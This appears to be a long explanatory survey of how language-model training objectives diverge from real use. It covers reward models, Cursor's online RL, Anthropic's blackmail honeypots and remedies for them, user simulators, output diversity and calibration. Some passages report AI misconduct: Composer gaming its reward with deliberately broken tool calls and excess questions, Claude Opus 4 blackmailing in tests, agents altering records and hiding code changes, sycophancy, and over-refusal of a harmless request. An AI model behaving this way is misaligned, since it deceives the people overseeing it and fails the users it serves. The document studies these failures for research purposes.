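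There is no mathematical link between a reward model's accuracy and the reward a language model earns in RL, or between that reward and the final evaluation results. Lambert and Calandra argue that developers nonetheless treat a rising reward as proof of a better model, and spend extra compute looking for training runs in which it rises steadily. This makes the mismatch in RLHF easier to overlook than the one in next-token prediction, since few developers treat a low next-token loss as a direct measure of how good an assistant is.

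Their examples include a Llama 2 chat model that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, that is, stop a running program. Training had apparently taught it to avoid violent-sounding requests, even harmless ones. They attribute ChatGPT's wordiness and hedging to the same cause, a reward model that scores phrases too highly when they don't help the user.

Lambert and Calandra report that reward models usually agree with held-out human preferences at most 60 to 75 percent of the time. Some of that shortfall arises because people disagree with each other, as InstructGPT's labellers did. The rest allows RL to find replies that the reward model scores too highly, as happened in Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation project.

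Even a reward model that predicted every thumbs-up correctly would not have solved OpenAI's problem, because it would still reward flattery wherever users like being flattered. Collecting more ratings from real users reduces errors in predicting ratings, but it doesn't make those ratings a better measure of what is good for them. Lambert and Calandra see a benefit in retraining reward models on user data, because it lets developers correct faults such as evasiveness as they appear, but they warn that it adds a second feedback loop that is harder to reason about. Their position paper has no experiments and doesn't estimate how often a rising reward misleads developers.

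### Live feedback in a code editor

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has also trained models on its users' reactions, with better results. Its Tab model suggests the next edit as a programmer types, and the programmer can accept it by pressing Tab. The model handles over 400 million requests a day. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain wanted it to make no suggestion when it had no good basis for one. They describe how GitHub Copilot earlier used a separate small model to estimate from 11 features whether to show a suggestion, and hid those scoring below 15 percent. Cursor instead used RL to change the model that writes the suggestions.

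In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and silence 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

A suggestion with a 40 percent chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10 percent chance has an average reward of −0.15. The model therefore gets the most reward by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 percent. The reward actually used also depends on the suggestion's size and on further edits elsewhere in the code.

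This kind of RL needs users' reactions to the current model's suggestions, because the previous version would have made different ones. Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect enough data for the next update. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. If the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79\times1.28\approx1.01$). The model therefore did more than drop its less certain suggestions, since that alone would have reduced the number accepted.

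Acceptance rates can also mislead. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that GitHub optimised the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, which could favour a large number of short, simple suggestions. GitHub then started to optimise for other measures too, including how many characters users accept and then keep.

### Rewards that an agent exploited

Cursor later used the same approach for Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. Developers usually train such agents in simulated coding environments. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues point out that simulating a computer is much easier than simulating the person directing the agent, so they trained Composer on its interactions with real users. In each cycle, which took about five hours, they collected billions of tokens of interactions, turned users'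 responses into rewards, updated the model and checked it against a set of tests before release.

In A/B tests on Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28 percent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent and response times fell by 10.3 percent. These gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues don't give margins of error or starting rates. The first two measures also probably resemble the rewards, and OpenAI's A/B test had the same weakness.

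The model also found ways to earn reward without helping anyone. Composer calls tools to read files or run commands, and Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid calls. The model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so that those failures didn't count against it. Cursor fixed this by treating broken calls as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a question, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Asking is sometimes right, but the reward didn't discourage asking too often, and the share of replies that contained edits began to fall. Cursor noticed the drop because it was monitoring that share separately from the reward, and then changed the reward.

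Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to get away with, and that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. The second claim is true by definition, but the GPT-4o update shows that a reward can fail to capture what users want. Cursor and OpenAI both trained on real use, but Cursor can tell more easily whether its model helped, because an edit that stays in working code is better evidence than a rating given on the spot. A programmer who accepts a bad edit will often find out when the program fails, and then remove it. Somebody who gets bad advice about a marriage may give it a thumbs-up and not learn for months that it was bad, if ever.

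### Training on dilemmas like the test

Anthropic tested models from several developers in fictional scenarios that tempted them to misbehave, which it calls honeypots. In the best-known one, the model works through a company's emails, learns that an employee is about to shut it down and finds evidence that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96 percent of runs. The problem began with the usual mismatch between training and use, since nearly all of Claude's training for good conduct at the time consisted of chats without the tools that an agent uses.

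*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an obvious remedy, which was to train the model on similar situations. The researchers had Claude generate tens of thousands of honeypots and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on replies in which the model did not misbehave. They also tried a very different dataset, called "difficult advice", in which the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. The rates below are averages over three tests, which tempt the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

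| Further training | Tokens | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Honeypots, replies that resist the temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, replies that also reason about ethics | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice, without the final rewriting | | 19% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |

Some 10,000 examples of good behaviour in nearly the same situation as the test thus had surprisingly little effect. The replies in these examples often dismissed the temptation in passing. In one, an AI that assesses damaged boat propellers considers the threat from a rival system at length, then rules out sabotage in a single sentence. To get better replies, the researchers generated new ones with an instruction to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to oppose deception, then removed the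 instruction before training. The actions in the examples stayed the same, but the replies now explained them, and training on these replies reduced the rate to 3 percent.

One example of difficult advice, picked at random, comes from a security engineer at an electricity network. Attackers are exploiting a rule that people must approve any defensive measure affecting more than 10 percent of the network's capacity, and the engineer asks whether to raise the limit. Claude declines to choose a number. It suggests letting the software take small, reversible measures immediately and keeping human approval for anything that could seriously disrupt the supply. For examples like this, Claude drafted and revised the question, wrote an answer, and then rewrote the answer with the relevant part of its constitution in view. (The constitution is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave.)

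The difficult-advice data matched the best honeypot result with about a twenty-eighth of the tokens. This count excludes the compute used for drafting and rewriting. The comparison also favours the advice data because only its answers went through the final rewriting. Without that step, the advice data gave a rate of 19 percent, far worse than the 3 percent from honeypots with the added instruction, though the honeypot set was probably much larger. Kutasov and colleagues don't report a version in which Claude rewrote its honeypot replies in the same way. The table is therefore good evidence that reply quality matters, but weaker evidence that dilemmas unlike the test are better for training.

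The stronger evidence against matching the test comes from behavior in other situations, where Anthropic uses an automated assessment to check for many kinds of misconduct. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the same work, reports that training on prompts very similar to the test did not improve the results of this assessment. The model trained on difficult advice had the best overall result on an older version of it. Anthropic saw a similar pattern in its products. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models, which were not trained on honeypots. These models also differ in other ways.

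This resembles the problem with HRM-Text's benchmark scores, which became less informative because of practice for the test. The problem is worse when the test measures good conduct, because the blackmail scenario was meant as a sample of a much larger class of situations. If a developer trains on that scenario and the model stops failing there, the developer loses a warning while most of the danger remains.

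### Documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude sometimes reads a honeypot as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it with the AI behaving as AIs do in the science fiction it was trained on. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This explanation resembles the one for the invented forum, where the model's answer depended on which author it was writing as. Post-training had taught the model how Claude behaves in a chat, but the model could still write an agent in a thriller as a different character.

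They therefore went back to next-token prediction on documents, before any chat training. Claude wrote blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts about its constitution, some of them critical, and fictional stories in which AIs behave well. The team generated about a hundred document types, split them into several thousand subtypes and had Claude write and revise examples of each. None of these documents looked like a conversation with an assistant, and the stories weren't about blackmail.

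Training on over 300 million tokens of such text cut the rate of blackmail from above 60 percent to 25 percent, and from 65 to 19 percent in the best reported result. These models started from a base model and received only generic chat training afterwards, so their figures can't be compared directly with the table's. Adding about 12,000 stories whose characters handle difficult conversations calmly and set healthy boundaries cut misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the psychological theme mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked.

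They also converted each set of documents into chats, in which a user asks about Claude's values and Claude replies with the same information. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better than those trained on the chats, and made up less about it. Their advantage was smaller on open-ended questions about values. The researchers suggest that a model learns facts mainly from documents, and that a chat in which the assistant states facts the model has never seen may teach it to invent things. Gudibande and colleagues gave the same warning about imitating ChatGPT's answers. In FineInstructions, by contrast, models did better with questions and answers than with web pages, but those models had no ordinary pretraining and had to learn from that text how to answer at all.

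The later stages were still needed after training on the documents. In experiments on a smaller Claude model, versions that behaved better at the start of RL kept their lead throughout, and the effects of documents, chat examples and RL added up. Adding tool descriptions to chat-based RL prompts, a superficial kind of matching, also made misconduct in the honeypots fall somewhat faster, even though the tools were of no use for the requests.

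### How far good conduct carries

Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. In a later study of other simulated deployments, though, Anthropic found agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. In December, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Training on the advice and documents generalised further than training on the honeypots, but apparently not far enough to prevent failures like these.

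Training against tests sometimes carries over to other settings. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy. For each fault, the agents tried to improve scores on several benchmarks at once without damaging the model's general abilities. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, in longer simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Requiring improvement on several benchmarks together may rule out some methods that suit only one. However, all ten faults already had public benchmarks, whereas OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy until after the GPT-4o update.

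## When the use is not answering: simulating users, varied writing and calibrated guesses

In most of the cases so far, people wanted a model to answer a request or carry out a task. But a developer may need a model that behaves like a customer, and a writer may want twenty different openings for a story. Training a model to be a good assistant can make it worse at these uses, which may be closer to predicting human text.

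### Training on the user's side

Developers test assistants in long conversations, and they often save time by prompting a second assistant model to play the user. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, trained a model for the part instead. They started from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT, and trained on about 344,000 of them. GPT-4o summarised each user's goal, leaving out the details. The new model, UserLM, then learned to predict what the user wrote:

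$$L_{\text{user}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K+1}\log\pi_\theta(u_k\mid z,u_1,a_1,\dots,u_{k-1},a_{k-1})\right]$$

$z$ is the goal, $u_k$ is the user's $k$-th message and $a_k$ is the assistant's reply to it. $u_{K+1}$ is a marker that ends the conversation after the user's $K$ messages, so the model also learns when people stop. This is the response-only loss with the user and assistant roles reversed.

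The table compares GPT-4o, prompted to act as a user, with two versions of the 8-billion-parameter UserLM. One started from a Llama base model and the other from the assistant version of that model.

| | Prompted GPT-4o | UserLM from assistant | UserLM from base | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI detector's confidence that a person wrote the text | 3.3% | 56.5% | 80.2% | 90.2% |
| Word overlap with the stated goal | 7.7% | 8.9% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
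| Ending conversations where people did (F1, out of 100) | 1.4 | 57.0 | 63.5 | |
| Staying in the user's role | 38.9% | 95.5% | 94.0% | |
| Keeping to the goal when the assistant suggests another | 71.0% | 97.8% | 94.7% | |

When GPT-4o played the user, it still wrote like an assistant, even with instructions to spread its request over several messages and make occasional typos. In the test of roles, the user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it doesn't know and asks for help. GPT-4o, as the user, then tried to answer the question about 61 percent of the time. The smaller GPT-4o mini did so about 20 percent of the time, so a better assistant doesn't necessarily imitate users better.

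Starting from the base model made UserLM's messages more natural but didn't help it keep to its role or goal. Naous and colleagues suggest that base models begin closer to real users because people wrote much of their training text. The 8-billion-parameter base model still needed training on users' messages, though. Before that training, it predicted them slightly worse than its assistant version did on a separate set of conversations.

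### What a harder user shows

Naous and colleagues then had GPT-4o act as the assistant and try to solve 65 mathematics and programming tasks in conversation with each simulated user. It succeeded in 74.6 percent of conversations when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and in 57.4 percent when UserLM did. They conclude that assistants struggle with realistic users.

Some of that drop probably comes from UserLM leaving out facts the assistant needed. In mathematics, where success fell from 85 to 46 percent, UserLM revealed only 76.5 percent of the necessary information on average, compared with 97.1 percent for GPT-4o. In programming, where the two revealed similar amounts, success fell only from 70 to 63 percent. The researchers also discarded UserLM messages longer than 25 words, because long messages tended to reveal the whole problem. The experiment shows that the choice of simulated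 user matters a great deal, but the 17-point drop is a poor estimate of how much assistants struggle with real people.

Simulated users can also make assistants look worse than they are, even without such a filter. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, compared simulated users with people in four countries on customer-service tasks. Tests with prompted simulators underestimated the agent's performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones.

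Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, used RL to try to fix UserLM's omissions. They rewarded a new model for conveying the whole request, ending at the right time and fooling a small classifier trained to tell its messages from real ones. They counted a conversation as valid if it was complete and fooled at least one of three detectors. After RL, 46.2 percent of the new model's conversations were valid, compared with 27.8 percent before RL, 13.0 percent for the original UserLM and 6.7 percent for a prompted GPT-5.6 model. Real conversations were valid 80.2 percent of the time.

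The classifier had to be retrained every 25 steps. When it was kept fixed, the model settled on a narrow range of message lengths that fooled it, and only 7.8 percent of conversations were valid. Even with retraining, two of the three detectors recognised the model more easily after RL than before. RL made the simulated user much better at conveying its request, but the evidence that it became more humanlike is mixed.

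A more realistic simulated user can also help train a better assistant. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant by RL, changing only the simulated user, which was either a prompted assistant model or the same model fine-tuned on WildChat users. In a writing study with 283 people, participants preferred the assistant trained with the prompted user to the original assistant 50.6 percent of the time, no detectable improvement. They preferred the one trained with the fine-tuned user to the original 58.1 percent of the time. The assistant trained with the prompted user had adapted to a user unlike real people. AI judges scored its conversations 88.5 out of 100 with that simulated user, but 72.9 with the fine-tuned one.

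### Games that punish a favourite move

Some uses need a model to be unpredictable. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compares the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base models with four post-trained versions of each. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the post-trained models strongly favoured 7. The base models also chose 7 most often, but their answers were spread much more evenly.

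Asking for ten numbers at once made the totals more even but revealed another habit. In ten truly random draws from eleven numbers, the expected number of repeats is

$$10-11\left(1-\left(\tfrac{10}{11}\right)^{10}\right)\approx 3.2$$

and a list with no repeats should turn up about once in 650 tries. The base models most often produced three repeats. For every post-trained model, the most common number was zero.

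This failure matters little by itself, because a program can supply random numbers, but in games a predictable player loses. West and Potts had the models play against an opponent that could see the probability of each move and chose the best response to the most likely one. The table gives wins minus losses, in percentage points, for the 70-billion-parameter models. Tulu is an open post-training recipe.

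| Player | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0.0 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, supervised stage only | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, full recipe | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Llama's own post-training | −50.1 | −38.0 |

Few real opponents can read a model's probabilities, so these scores exaggerate the practical cost.

They also asked the 70-billion-parameter models for four-line poems and had people compare them. On all four topics, people judged the base model's poem the most original and a post-trained model's the most pleasant. Their overall preference correlated with pleasantness (a rank correlation of 0.34) but hardly at all with originality (−0.08). The test was small, with five poems per model on each topic, but it suggests why training on preferences might make writing more conventional.

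### How alike are assistants' answers?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each, and used an embedding model to score how similar the answers were. For 79 percent of model-question combinations, the model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8, whereas random pairs of answers to different questions scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Different models also gave similar answers to each other, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82. For example, most chose a river when asked for a metaphor about time.

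Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two sensible answers to the same question will look similar when compared with answers to unrelated questions. They found that even answers expressing different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median similarity of about 0.7. Some sameness remained after they corrected for this, and in their own test of 15 newer models, 80.5 percent of answers mentioned a river. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither group had a usable sample of human answers, so nobody can say whether the models are less varied than people.

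The main results in *Artificial Hivemind* also don't compare assistants with their base models. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, made that comparison for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They sampled 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the outputs differed in meaning. The version that reasons at length kept 38 percent of the base model's diversity, and the version that answers directly kept 34 percent. Models trained from the base model by RL alone kept 93 percent.

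For the reasoning version, nearly all of the drop in diversity came from supervised fine-tuning, which uses the next-token loss, on demonstrations from two teacher models. The direct-answer version started from that less diverse model, trained on more varied sources, and recovered some of the lost diversity. Next-token prediction therefore doesn't preserve diversity by itself, because a model trained on text from two similar models learns to write like them.

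Less variety is sometimes an improvement. Some of the base model's variety in code and mathematics was different wrong answers. In story writing, both post-trained versions lost about 63 percent of the base model's diversity, but an AI judge preferred their stories more than 97 percent of the time. The assistant is therefore a better choice for someone who wants one good story, but may not be for someone collecting ideas. The high preference rate for the version trained with RL alone calls for some caution, because nothing in that training rewarded better stories.

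### Fitting a distribution and chasing a reward

A perfect next-token predictor would be exactly as varied as its source. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, turn this into a limit on how far a model's variety can be wrong. They measure variety by the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt coincide:

$$C(p)=\sum_a p(a)^2,\qquad |C(p)-C(q)|\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

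Here $p(a)$ is how often people give answer $a$, and $q$ is the model's distribution. $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is the model's loss on whole answers minus the lowest possible loss. If that difference is 0.01, the two chances differ by at most 0.1. The effective number of choices is $1/C$, so $C$ is 1/11 for a fair choice among eleven numbers.

A reward has a different optimum. In RL with a penalty for drifting from the starting model $\pi_0$, the best possible policy is

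$$\pi^*(o\mid c)\propto\pi_0(o\mid c)\,\exp\!\big(r(c,o)/\beta\big)$$

Suppose the starting model chooses evenly among the eleven numbers, and the reward model scores 7 0.1 points above the others. With $\beta=0.02$, as in InstructGPT, 7 becomes $e^5\approx148$ times as likely as any other number and gets about 94 percent of the probability. The effective number of choices falls from 11 to about 1.1. Without the penalty, the best policy would always say 7. Real training may stop well before this optimum, but it pushes toward it even when raters have only a slight preference. More accurate ratings wouldn't help, as with users' liking for flattery.

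### Getting variety back

The easiest remedy is to ask for several answers at once. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes verbalized sampling, in which a user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. The probabilities may be unnecessary, because *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for many answers without them worked about as well. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o's coverage was 87.2 percent with probabilities and 92.8 percent without, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's was 93.8 percent with them and 92.4 percent without.

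Rewording a request also helps somewhat. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, and one measure of the variety in the models' answers nearly tripled. The most common idea became less dominant, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. Raising the sampling temperature, which flattens the model's probabilities, is less useful. When West and Potts did this for random number generation, much of the added probability went to outputs that weren't valid answers.

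Training on varied human answers addresses the problem more directly. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four assistant models on responses to three large social surveys. Before fine-tuning, two answers from the same model matched more often than two people's answers did for three of the models, with median ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. With enough data, fine-tuning brought the ratio close to 1 for all four. On programming problems, some models' solutions initially varied more than people's did, and fine-tuning reduced the variety. The method needs a sample of the people the model is supposed to represent, which a developer may not have.

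Before RL, *PRISM* (2026) trains models to produce several kinds of correct answer on demand. In mathematics and code, this kept the models' attempts varied during RL, so they had more approaches to learn from.

### Confidence before and after post-training

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 70 percent confidence are right 70 percent of the time. Next-token prediction encourages calibration for the same reason it preserves variety. A right-or-wrong reward, as in Reinforcement Pre-Training, does not encourage the model to express doubt.

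OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 compared the model before and after post-training and found that its calibration got worse. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, repeated this kind of comparison on MMLU with six newer models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They grouped the probabilities that a model gave to the answer options into ten bands and calculated

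$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{10}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\operatorname{acc}(B_m)-\operatorname{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

This expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. $B_m$ is the set of predictions in band $m$, and $N$ is the total number of predictions. If a model gives 90 percent confidence to a group of answers and 70 percent of them are right, the gap for that group is 20 points.

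Averaged over the six models, accuracy rose from 68.1 percent for the base versions to 72.9 percent for the assistants in their chat format, but calibration error also rose, from 6.2 to 22.0 points. It rose from 5.7 to 10.9 for the largest Llama model and from 6.2 to 42.1 for the smallest Gemma. Most of the increase in calibration error occurred even without the chat format, so post-training itself was the main cause. Asking the models to state their confidence in words or percentages did not remove the problem.

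Scoring rules may make calibration worse. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so even a wild guess is worth making. A penalty for wrong answers, like Cursor's for rejected code suggestions, would make guessing worthwhile only above some level of confidence.

A developer can also reward good estimates directly. Suppose a model states a confidence $q$ and loses $(q-y)^2$ points, where $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model is right 70 percent of the time, it loses 0.21 points on average by stating 0.7 and 0.30 by claiming certainty, so it does better by stating its actual accuracy. Energy-based fine-tuning improved calibration on code and may be another way to get good estimates.

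Some remedies for poor calibration need no retraining. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that assistants were, on average, 16 to 27 points more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it came from the user. Presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking about its confidence lowered the average calibration error by 10 to 26 points, depending on how they asked. This narrowed the gap with the base models.

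Post-training also seems to preserve the base model's internal representation of its uncertainty. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) identified a pattern in base models' internal activations that tracks confidence. Adding this pattern to the assistant versions' activations, or subtracting it, changed the confidence they stated in all three model families tested. As with Laubrock's judgments of AI authorship, the assistants may still contain useful information that their answers don't reflect.
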